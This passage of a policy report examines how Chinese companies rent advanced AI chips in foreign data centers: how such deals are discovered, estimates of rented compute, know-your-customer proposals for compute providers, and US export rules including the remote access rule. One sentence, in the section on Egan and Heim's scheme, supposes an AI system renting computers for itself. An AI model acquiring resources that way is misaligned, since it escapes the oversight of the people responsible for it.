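A customer may also try to influence who lends. Green Mountain, a Norwegian data center company with ByteDance as a tenant, sought financing in 2024. The Financial Times' *Data centre deals attract billions despite geopolitical tensions* cited people familiar with the matter who said ByteDance had stipulated that no American investors or banks could take part. Macquarie's investment arm led the financing, joined by Japanese, German and Austrian institutions. ByteDance responded that it works with financial institutions around the world, including American ones.

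The lenders behind Southeast Asia's data centers are only partly known. The French bank Natixis counted $48 billion in syndicated loans, which several lenders share, for data centers there since 2023. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* reports that Natixis traced 31 percent to banks in the region, 19 percent to European banks and 12 percent to Chinese ones, but could not identify the lenders of the remaining 38 percent. News of loan talks sometimes leaks. Bloomberg's *Chinese Data Center Firm Zdata Seeks $500 Million Private Loan* (2025) named Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent as clients of Zdata, which wanted to build in the Malaysian state of Johor. But a client list does not show which clients will use a particular building.

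Tenders, which invite suppliers to bid for a stated quantity, can reveal demand before the buyer has chosen a supplier. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in April 2026, used tender documents and other reports to estimate Chinese rentals of computing power in American, European and Asian data centers. A tender does not prove that anyone delivered the capacity, and private companies can negotiate deals without publishing a tender.

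Customs records are useful for tracing equipment. The Baker Institute (2025), a research institute in Texas, reviewed commercial customs data and found that close to a billion dollars' worth of equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei had gone into Mexico. Researchers could look for shipments of AI servers in the same way, but customs records would not show later rentals of those servers, which involve no shipment. Chipmakers' accounts also lack this detail. According to Asia Times, about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026 came from Singapore, but that figure does not show which data centers received the chips or who rented them.

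### Satellite images and power use

Nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat, and large data centers remove this heat with equipment that is visible from above. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, uses this equipment to estimate the size of a site. Jacobs describes the method in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center boom*. Epoch's researchers find a site through public sources such as building permits, identify the type of cooling on satellite images, and count the cooling units and their fans. A model then estimates the site's power from the number and diameter of the fans and the size of the units. The researchers can also compare images over time to see when new buildings and equipment appear.

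The cooling model can be wrong by a factor of two, depending on fan speed. With its other evidence included, Epoch is 80 percent confident that the true capacity lies between 66 and 150 percent of its estimate, according to PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI*. For a site estimated at 100 megawatts, that range corresponds to 47,000 to 107,000 H100s. In November 2025, the sites in Epoch's database accounted for about 15 percent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Epoch's researchers acknowledge that they might not be able to determine who uses a data center, or how much, even with a perfect analysis of it.

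An accurate estimate of the Glomfjord site's total capacity would not isolate the contract for Spring's 2,304 chips from those of other customers. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, together they draw less than 5 of the site's 30 megawatts.

Satellite images are more informative where one tenant fills a site. In November 2026, ChinaTalk used Epoch's data to find that data centers with probable Chinese tenants in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam had added computing power equivalent to about 700,000 H100s between January and October. Three data centers in Johor hold about 94 percent of the overseas computing power that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Two of these, Nusajaya and Kempas, belong to the operator DayOne, and the third belongs to Bridge Data Centres.

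ChinaTalk used DayOne's revenue to link its buildings to a tenant. DayOne earns 69 percent of its revenue from "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform", which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. The description fits, and ByteDance's known expansion in Johor makes the identification more likely. But the percentage covers DayOne's whole business, so it does not show how much of either building ByteDance occupies. It also does not show how much computing power ByteDance gets for each dollar.

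Official power figures are usually too broad to reveal an undisclosed computing deal. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that the country's 117 data centers had a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. That total includes data centers that run ordinary cloud services for social media and online shops. To use electricity as evidence of an AI lease, an investigator would need readings for individual buildings and a way to find out what equipment was inside.

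### Leaks and congressional disclosures

Leaks often identify the parties to a deal, which satellite images can't do. On 30 September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Tencent had agreed earlier that year to rent about 100,000 advanced chips from Oracle for five years, a deal that Oracle later cancelled. The estimated price was $7 billion, with about 30 percent payable in advance, according to The Business Times' *China’s Tencent leases 100,000 chips from Oracle to accelerate AI push*. Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

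The prepayment had already affected Tencent's accounts. Sky News Arabia's *تينسنت تستأجر 100 ألف شريحة ذكاء اصطناعي من أوراكل* reports that it contributed to Tencent's negative free cash flow of 13.8 billion yuan (about $2 billion) in the second quarter, the company's first negative figure in more than a decade. A reader of the accounts could have seen that Tencent was spending heavily, but would have needed the leak to link some of that spending to Oracle.

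Congress can publish information that a government agency holds but keeps confidential. On 19 November 2026, the House of Representatives disclosed that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for licences covering 1.12 million of Nvidia's H200 chips for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS had returned all the applications without acting on them, according to ChinaTalk. The disclosure is good evidence of how much computing power the two companies wanted, but not of how much they rented, because leasing from another company's data center did not require such an application at the time.

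### Traces in released models

A finished model may contain hints about the hardware that trained it. In 2026, Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, examined Chinese models and concluded that six leading ones from four developers showed signs of having been trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Chinese developers could obtain those chips only by renting or smuggling them, according to ChinaTalk.

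Such traces are possible because each generation of chips handles some number formats and calculations more efficiently than others. Blackwell, for example, was Nvidia's first generation with hardware support for 4-bit floating-point numbers, so a model built around that format would be a reason to suspect that its developer used Blackwell chips. It would not be proof, because developers can convert a model to a lower precision after training it on older chips, or choose a format to suit customers who will run the model on newer ones.

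Examining a model to identify the type of chip it was trained on requires no cooperation from the compute provider, so it can contradict a developer's claim to have used only domestic chips. This works only if the developer releases the model in enough detail to examine. Even a correct identification leaves most of the deal unknown, including who provided the chips, how many there were, and whether they were rented in Johor or smuggled into China.

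### How long discovery takes

Some deals become known before the customer receives anything, while others run for over a year before they come to light. ServerNews' *Tencent арендовала 100 тыс. чипов у Oracle чтобы ускорить развитие своих ИИ-систем* gives dates for several of these deals. For example, it reports that the neocloud Aolani had been renting H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025, which became known in March 2026 along with news of a larger deal. Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers* relays a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance had been increasing their training in Southeast Asia since April 2025.

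| Deal or activity | Start | Discovery | Source of the discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nscale's planned contract with ByteDance | Pending in April 2025 | April 2025 | Leaked offering document | None |
| Spring's use of Nscale's chips in Norway | 2025 | 2026 | Loan agreement in listing documents | More than a year after the first loan payment |
| ByteDance's rental of H100 servers from Aolani | February 2025 | March 2026 | Press report | About 13 months |
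| Growth in Alibaba's and ByteDance's training in Southeast Asia | April 2025 | November 2025 | Leak to the press | About seven months |
| Tencent's lease from Oracle | First half of 2026 | September 2026 | Leak to the press | Three to nine months |
| Tencent's lease from Nscale in Indonesia | Delivery due in early 2027 | December 2026 | Leaked internal documents | None, counting from delivery |

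These delays are probably shorter than for private deals in general, because the table can include only deals that someone has discovered. The largest contracts also involve more lenders, suppliers and employees who might talk. Spring's chips were slightly more powerful than the 5,000 H100s in the earlier test case, so they could reach the EU's training threshold in about eight weeks. A customer could train a large model and return the chips in much less time than it took to discover most of these deals.

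### Estimates of how much computing power China rents

Researchers have tried to add up the known deals in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in this unit is usually its peak speed at 8-bit precision divided by that of an H100.

| Estimate | China's rented computing power | China's total | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million (range 0.6 to 1.8 million) | 2.8 million | 37% |
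| King, May 2026 | 0.67 to 9 million | Not part of the range | – |
| Institute for Progress, for the end of 2026 | About 1 million | 4.6 million | 22–24% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million in large clusters | – | About 20% |

For its April estimate, ChinaTalk listed known or suspected clusters and gave each a range of possible sizes. The ByteDance–Oracle cluster in Johor contributed the most uncertainty. A simulation picked a random value from each range, added the values up and repeated this many times to find the median total. It also multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered deals, but there is little evidence on how large this multiplier should be.

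Smuggled chips present a similar problem. Epoch AI counts about 300,000 H100-equivalents in publicly alleged smuggling cases. Using a model, it estimates a total of 660,000 by the end of 2025, more than twice the public count, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Nobody knows whether the ratio for rented chips is higher or lower.

A second article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimated the total from how much computing China needs to train its models and serve their users. It also arrived at about 2.8 million. The authors worked independently and compared results only afterwards, which makes the total more credible. But this estimate does not show how much of the computing took place on rented chips, so it offers little support for the 37 percent share.

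In November, ChinaTalk used a new model and lowered the rented share from over a third to about a fifth. If the 1.2 million H100-equivalents it places in large rented clusters are about a fifth of the total, the total is about 6 million, more than twice the April figure. The lower share therefore does not mean that Chinese companies had given up rented chips. Rented chips still make up about a third of the chips that ChinaTalk considers usable for training the most advanced models, which are those in clusters of more than 2,000. ChinaTalk describes its numbers as illustrative.

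The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated a similar share in October 2026. The Business Times reports the estimate as 23 percent for 2026 and 32 percent for 2027, while iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) gives 24 and 31 percent. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives the underlying figures as about 1 million of 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million of 8.8 million by the end of 2027. The institute says the quantity is hard to measure because cloud companies and data center developers rarely disclose their customers or how much capacity each one uses.

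King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, instead calculated upper and lower limits. She started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers sold from 2022 to 2025. She subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services, which left about 16 million, and then the computing power used by leading American developers, which left 11 million. After looking more closely at the remaining buyers, she reduced this to about 9 million available for rent, her upper limit. Her lower limit, 670,000, comes from reported Chinese rentals. She thinks the true figure is likely near the lower limit if those reports are accurate.

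About a million H100-equivalents is therefore a reasonable estimate for 2026, but the agreement between researchers is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were independent. ChinaTalk and King both rely on Epoch's chip data and on press reports of the same large deals. If journalists have missed a whole group of customers, both estimates will be too low. Epoch's worldwide totals are based on financial reports and analysts' estimates, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* notes.

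Natixis could not identify the tenants of nearly a third of operating data center capacity in its study of Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, four countries that researchers watch closely. Using known owners and tenants, the bank linked 32 percent of capacity to China. The share rose to 63 percent when it assumed that every unknown tenant was Chinese.

Rentals inside the United States are even harder to estimate. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says Chinese companies probably rent chips there too, but that much less information is available. It suggests they prefer other countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home. That preference would explain the lack of reports, but so would too few people looking for such deals. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power served companies based in China, and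 none would say.

### Small leases, sublets and actual use

A company that rents a few hundred chips doesn't need its own building, so satellite images won't reveal the lease. The lease is also too small for the company to appear as a major customer in a filing, and the provider may not need a new loan to supply the chips. ChinaTalk considers Chinese access to neoclouds the least understood part of its estimate. It had heard many accounts of Chinese customers repeatedly asking neoclouds for capacity, but could not determine how many neoclouds had agreed.

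When computing power is sublet, even a large leak can fail to show who uses it. Internal records of Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud under criminal investigation in the United States, list $13.3 billion in chip deals, with orders, deposits and loans. They do not identify the end users of the computing power, according to Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others*.

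Outsiders rarely get evidence of how computing power is used, and it usually comes from people who were close to the work. CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* recounts a June 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that Chinese engineers had taken hard drives full of training data into Malaysian data centers and trained models on the restricted chips there. A loan agreement or a satellite image would not have shown whether the engineers had rented the chips to train models or to recommend videos. That difference can decide whether a data center needs a licence, because the remote access rule exempts computing power used exclusively for commercial recommender systems.

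## Finding the real customer behind a contract

A compute provider first knows its customer as an account with a name, a billing address and a means of payment. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks require it to find out more. For computing power, a check may establish three separate things:

- Account holder: the person or company that signs the contract and pays.
- Beneficial owner: whoever ultimately owns or controls the account holder.
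- End user: the party for whom the chips do the work.

When Nscale rented out its B200 chips in Norway, the account holder was Spring and the beneficial owner was its parent, ByteDance, which was presumably also the end user. But if a Singaporean-owned engineering firm in Singapore rented the same chips to train a model for a client in Shanghai, the provider could correctly identify the firm and its owners without ever learning about the client.

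### From banks to compute providers

Many countries require banks to vet their customers and report suspicious transactions, as Allison and Triolo (2024) explain in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out AI chips. At the time, American cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced chips. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting to Chinese customers, partly because it would encourage China to develop its own chips or rent elsewhere. They also saw an advantage in renting over exporting, since a provider can cut off a customer at any time while a government can't recall an exported chip.

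Egan and Heim's scheme would apply only above a threshold of total computing, to avoid burdening small customers. Providers could estimate each customer's total from the chip-hours they already bill for. An H100 running at 16-bit precision and 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would correspond to about 7 million chip-hours. Providers would have to collect information on customers above the threshold, look for fraud, keep records, and report anyone who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Egan and Heim also wanted a check that every customer was a genuine legal entity, so that an AI system could not rent computers for itself.

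The following year, Heim and colleagues described four roles for compute providers: securing models and data against theft, keeping records that link the use of their chips to real customers, verifying customers' identities and activities, and enforcing rules by restricting service to customers who break them. The records help investigators after an incident. Airlines already have similar duties to keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding. KYC is mostly record keeping and identity verification. Heim and colleagues wanted the United States to extend it to domestic customers with very large workloads, because the government's plans at the time covered only foreign customers.

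### The US rule proposed in January 2024

Those plans began with an order President Trump signed in January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia broke into American government networks in the SolarWinds attack. The order directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. According to Allison and Triolo, the work stalled when the industry objected, then resumed with a new focus on AI. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added duties related to training large models.

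The Department of Commerce (2024) published its proposed rule on 29 January 2024. It would cover American companies that rent out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, it sets no minimum size for identity checks, which would apply even to free trials.

Each provider would need a written customer identification program. Before opening an account, it would have to determine whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. The proposal defines a beneficial owner as an individual who owns at least 25 percent of the customer or exercises substantial control over it. US persons include American citizens, permanent residents and companies, as well as anyone located in the United States. If the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, the provider would have no further duties for that account.

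For foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, the provider would collect:

- names and addresses, including the locations from which the customer will use the service
- for a company, the country under whose law it exists and the names of its beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which the customer uses or manages the account, with the date and time of each access.

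The internet addresses customers log in from could reveal what company documents do not. If a Singapore customer's engineers regularly log in from Shenzhen, the provider has a reason to ask who they work for. A customer can hide its location by routing the connection through another country, so a Singapore address would not prove that the customer had told the truth.

The provider would then verify the customer's identity, using documents, other methods or both, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. Its program would have to specify when to refuse a customer it couldn't verify and when to restrict or close the account. The provider would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

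American providers would also be responsible for their foreign resellers, each of which would need its own identification program. If the Commerce Department asked for a reseller's program, the provider would have ten days to supply it. A provider that knew a reseller had failed to correct its shortcomings would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

Every year, providers would certify their own programs and those of their foreign resellers. The certification form includes the number of customers, a list of foreign resellers, and the number of foreign accounts whose holders the provider has not verified, but not a list of customers. The department could therefore assess a provider's procedures but would usually have to request customers' names, unless a separate duty to report large training runs applied.

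If the department found that foreigners were using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, it could impose "special measures" that prohibit or restrict accounts for a particular person or for people in a particular country. Providers would have at least 180 days to comply, which is long enough for the customer with 5,000 H100s in the earlier test case to train three models past the EU's threshold.

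Allison and Triolo doubted that providers could verify all the information the government wanted. A cloud company would probably have to rely on the customer's own account of its safety tests and security breaches. They also expected objections from allied countries. A group of French AI experts had already warned President Macron that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance".

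The rule would also not apply to several deals that journalists have uncovered, because it covers only American providers and their resellers. Oracle would have had to identify Tencent, but Nscale would have had no duty to identify Spring, because Nscale is British and its chips were in Norway.

The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final rule. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, but the identification duties are based on Trump's own 2021 order. According to Simpson Thacher's *BIS Publishes Proposed Rule Imposing “Know Your Customer” and Reporting Requirements* (2024), providers would have a year to comply after a final rule is published, so even a rule published in December 2026 might not take effect for them until late 2027.

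A House bill drafted by Representative Gottheimer (2026) and dated 11 January 2026 would require the department to write identification rules for American cloud providers within 180 days of enactment. Providers would have to verify their foreign customers' identities and pass the results to the intelligence agencies and the government's cybersecurity agency if "an entity associated with a specified foreign entity" was using their service. The government would therefore receive some customers' names without requesting them. The bill takes its definition of a specified foreign entity from tax law but does not define "associated". The text has no bill number, and Congress does not appear to have passed it.

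Either measure would cover data centers inside the United States. The remote access rule does not apply to them, ChinaTalk notes, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia without triggering it.

### Which owners count

Once a provider knows who owns a customer, it needs a rule for deciding which owners matter. US export controls contain two such rules, but only one is in force.

The headquarters test applies to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. WilmerHale notes that BIS already used this test for exports of advanced chips. The remote access rule extends it to companies that use the chips' computing power from elsewhere.

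A customer's headquarters or parent company does not necessarily identify the end user. In October 2023, BIS began requiring a license to export advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule did not expressly state whether chips in Malaysia were "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on them. The remote access rule is more explicit because it covers access provided "to or for" such companies, including through an intermediary.

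The other test, in BIS's Affiliates Rule of September 2025, concerns a company's owners. BIS's Entity List names foreign companies and other parties that generally need a licence to receive certain American goods. The rule extends these restrictions to foreign companies at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the rule also counts owners on BIS's list of military end users and some parties under Treasury sanctions. It includes indirect holdings and adds together the shares of several listed owners.

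When holdings are indirect, the rule can cover a company in which a listed company has a small economic share and miss one in which it has a larger share. Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025) explains that the rule also covers companies at least half owned by an unlisted company that is itself subject to the restrictions. If a listed company owns 50 percent of company A, which owns 50 percent of company B, the restrictions apply to both, although the listed company's economic share of B is only 25 percent. If the listed company instead owned 49 percent of A, and A owned all of B, the restrictions would apply to neither, although the listed company's share of B would be 49 percent.

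The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the Affiliates Rule for one year in November 2025. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027, so the rule did not return on 10 November 2026, as Lowenstein Sandler had expected. Unless BIS acts again, the rule will come back into force when the extension ends. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce with China, under which Washington agreed to suspend the rule and Beijing agreed to suspend export restrictions on rare earth minerals.

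Crowell & Moring advises exporters that they must still follow up warning signs about a customer's ownership while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. Lowenstein Sandler says the suspension covers every change the rule made to the regulations, so any new duty the rule created is presumably on hold. An exporter that ignores a suspicious owner still takes a risk, because other restrictions remain in force.

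The following table applies the ownership tests to some possible customers, assuming that the 2024 proposal and the Affiliates Rule are both in force.

| Customer | Owners recorded under the 2024 proposal | Headquarters test | 50 percent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary of an unlisted Chinese company | Individuals with 25 percent or substantial control | Applies | Does not apply |
| Singapore company in which one listed Chinese company holds 30 percent | The same, if anyone qualifies through that stake | Probably does not apply | Does not apply |
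| Singapore company in which three listed Chinese companies hold 20 percent each | The same, but possibly nobody from the three companies | Unclear, as there may be no single parent | Applies |
| Malaysian reseller with Malaysian owners and Chinese customers | The reseller's Malaysian owners | Applies to its customers, if the supplier knows of them | Does not apply to the reseller |

### Subsidiaries, minority stakes, resellers and new owners

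A Singapore subsidiary such as Spring is the easiest case for the headquarters test, as long as someone traces the ownership chain to the top. Under the 2024 proposal, a beneficial owner must be an individual, so the provider would record the people who controlled the subsidiary, but not necessarily the name or headquarters of its parent. The headquarters test might no longer apply if a Chinese company's founders moved its headquarters to Singapore and left no parent in China, even if the same engineers in China continued to use the chips.

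The size of a minority stake may not reveal who controls a company. A Chinese investor that owns 30 percent of a developer may also have a veto over its budget, or be its only important customer. The 2024 proposal is meant to cover such cases by including "substantial control", but to assess that, a provider would need to see the shareholders' agreement, which is usually private. The records BIS expects under the remote access rule cover more than the headquarters test does. National Law Review says exporters should have records of whether a foreign data center's customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled by Chinese or other restricted parties.

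The real customer is harder to identify behind a chain of resellers. Suppose an American provider rents chips to a reseller in Singapore, which rents them to a reseller in Malaysia, which serves a customer in China. Under the 2024 proposal, the American provider would have to make sure that the Singapore reseller identified its customers, which would reveal the name of the Malaysian reseller. The proposal does not make clear whether the Singapore reseller would have to impose the same duty on the Malaysian one. Without that duty, the records could end with the Malaysian reseller.

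A customer's owner can also change after the provider has checked it. Suppose a Singaporean developer signs a one-year lease in January and a Chinese company buys the developer in April. The chips and the account name stay the same, and the same engineers may keep using the account. Under the 2024 proposal, the provider's program would have to require customers to report new beneficial owners, and the provider would have to check their information periodically. If the developer didn't report the sale and the provider reviewed its customers once a year, the lease could end before anyone noticed. More frequent checks would help, though company registers are sometimes out of date.

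### Megaspeed

Investigators sometimes distrust the intermediary itself, as with Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud whose internal records list $13.3 billion in chip deals. ChinaTalk cites reports that Megaspeed bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and once planned to rent 68.4 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia, enough for about 49,000 H100s.

The US government has confirmed only part of the story. According to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments, published on 17 November (Department of Justice, 2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials visited Megaspeed to check how it was using the chips and interviewed its chief executive,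 Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in the investigation, which is now criminal. The statement refers to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" and does not announce charges.

Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* relays a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" listing. The chips allegedly came either from Nvidia or through third parties, and then went to China. Nvidia has argued that the Commerce Department had allowed it to ship to Megaspeed. Megaspeed had already been accused in October 2025 of helping move about $2 billion of Nvidia chips into China. Asianet Newsable's *US Launches Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Exports* reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says its business is lawful.

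Accounts also differ on why the Commerce Department stepped back. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays another New York Times report linking the halt to the lawyer's intervention. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes the pause to the Justice Department. Both could be true. The joint statement does not mention a pause or a lawyer.

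If the report about Speedmatrix is correct, it shows why checking only the account holder is not enough. A supplier that blocks the name "Megaspeed" will keep serving a subsidiary with another name unless it also checks who owns the subsidiary. Indirect sales are harder to stop, because the distributor's name appears on the order instead of the end customer's.

Investigators would need more than ownership records to settle the rest of the case. If Megaspeed sent chips to China, they would need shipping records or a count of the chips in its data centers. If it kept the chips in Malaysia and rented them to Chinese companies, which was apparently lawful at the time, an inspection would find every chip in the right place. Investigators could identify the end users only from customer records or activity on the machines. A KYC scheme would normally leave Megaspeed to collect the customer records,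 even though it might have a reason to falsify them.

### How well identity checks work in finance

Financial-sector KYC, which Egan and Heim describe as mature, does not guarantee accurate identification. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested a related part of the system for their book *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as potential customers who wanted anonymity, they emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for others. Nearly half of the replies did not require proper identification, and more than a fifth required none. These firms are not banks, but under international standards they too should identify the people behind the companies they create. An AI chip customer could use such a firm to set up a company with no obvious link to its owner.

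The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze less than 1 percent of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. This suggests that a government could require identity checks throughout an industry and still miss most of the activity it was looking for. It does not show that KYC is useless, because the estimate reflects the work of police and courts as well as banks, and nobody knows how many criminals the checks deter.

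Compute providers can check their largest customers more easily than a retail bank can check its account holders. The bank has to check millions of accounts, many of them worth little to it, whereas a neocloud may have only a few customers with thousands of chips each. A neocloud can afford to hire investigators for a $110 million lease, as Nscale did for Spring because its lender insisted. For a customer who rents eight chips for an afternoon, a provider would probably rely on an automated check of a document and a payment card, much as an online bank does.

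## Permission before a deal: export licences for rented computing power

Once a compute provider has found out who its customer really is, it can usually decide for itself whether to go ahead. Pre-clearance gives that decision to an authority, which can stop a deal before the customer has used any chips. It takes three forms, which differ mainly in what happens if the authority does not respond.

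| Form | What the parties do | If the authority does not respond | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Apply for permission and wait for it | The deal cannot go ahead | The remote access rule |
| Notice with a waiting period | Describe the deal and wait for a set time | The deal goes ahead when the time runs out | US merger notices |
| Advance approval of trusted parties | Apply once, before any particular deal | Deals with approved parties go ahead | Validated end users under the AI Diffusion Rule |

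Under a licence system, a slow authority can block a deal without refusing it. With a waiting period, officials have to spot any problem before the period ends. Approving a company in advance saves work for both sides, but officials don't examine its later deals and learn about them only if the company has to report them.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its trusted operators

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have used all three forms. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a worldwide licence requirement for the most advanced chips, with exceptions. The rule updated the procedures for one of these, Notified Advanced Computing, an older exception based on notifying BIS. A customer could also receive small orders without a licence, up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

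The rule also created two kinds of trusted data center operator. A "universal validated end user" would have faced limits on where in the world it could place its computing power. A "national validated end user" would have faced a cap on the chips it could receive for each country. Both would have had to meet conditions on security and access. The basic security obligations were due to start on 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

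By then BIS had announced, in May 2025, that it would not enforce the rule. It rescinded the rule in November 2026, and Holland & Knight note that this also ended the authorization for validated data centers. That authorization might have given BIS something close to a register of large foreign operators, since each would have applied by name and accepted continuing conditions. BIS now learns about an operator mainly when someone applies for a licence or files a report involving it.

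Parts of the trusted-party approach remain. Exports of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates now need a licence unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved entities. In Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, BIS exempts recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent, as long as the exporter files monthly reports. BIS trusts these companies because of where they or their parents are based, without examining any of them first.

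### Twelve million TPP

The remote access rule replaced the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, on 19 November 2026, while the public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

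The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips, or servers containing them, if the exporter knows they are going to a foreign data center that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The same requirement applies to shipping them between foreign countries or transferring them within one. Restricted companies are those that meet the headquarters test for Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

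A lease exceeds the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP once it includes 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, or 334 B200s, at 36,000 each. Either group would take up only a small part of a modern data center. The 758 H100s draw about 1.1 megawatts, whereas BIS's May 2025 guidance had directed exporters' attention to data centers above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review.

Most of the deals that journalists have uncovered are far above the threshold.

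| Deal | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spring's 2,304 B200s in Norway | 82.9 million | 6.9 |
| Tencent's planned 6,000 or so GB300s in Indonesia | 324 million | 27 |
| Tencent's 100,000 chips from Oracle, if they were as powerful as H100s | 1.6 billion | 132 |
| The 1.12 million H200s that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for | 17.7 billion | 1,478 |

Because TPP measures capacity, the length of a lease does not affect the calculation. A Chinese company would exceed the threshold by renting 758 H100s for a weekend, but not by renting 757 for three years. At 16-bit precision and 40 percent of their peak speed, 757 H100s would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 13 months. Renting them for that long at $2.50 per chip-hour would cost about $17.5 million.

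According to AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a Chinese law firm's guide to the rule, it is unsettled whether BIS will measure each restricted customer's access separately or add up the access of all restricted customers in a data center. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s in the same building, each has access to 4.7 million TPP, but together they have 14.2 million. A data center that serves many small Chinese customers could therefore need a licence if BIS adds up their access, but not if it measures each customer separately.

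BIS also adds up chips in different buildings if these are "linked data centers". Sites count as linked if a network allows them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and a digital connection is enough. An operator with 500 H100s in Johor and 500 on Batam, all rented to one Chinese company, would fall below the threshold at each site. If its software can treat the two sites as one pool, the operator has to count their combined 15.8 million TPP. AnJie Broad point out that common ownership does not make two sites linked, so BIS would have to look at how the network works and how the operator schedules jobs. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider whether to keep the computing power they rent to restricted companies separate from the rest.

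### What an exporter must find out

The licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows at the time of the transaction. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and an authority can infer knowledge if a company deliberately avoided finding out. Without further rules, a server maker could still sell to a foreign data center and truthfully say it had never asked about the tenants.

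Under a BIS note to the rule, an exporter that wants to show it lacked knowledge must be able to provide evidence of the data center's own KYC checks, including those on its customers' owners. If the data center won't or can't answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. The exporter can rebut the presumption, but it must resolve the doubt before it ships.

This puts pressure on companies over which BIS might otherwise have little influence. A neocloud in Norway might ignore an American official's questionnaire if it didn't need its next shipment of Nvidia chips. The presumption is less effective against a data center that answers falsely. An exporter that receives a plausible customer list has the evidence BIS asked for and, unless something else looks suspicious, may have no reason to doubt the list.

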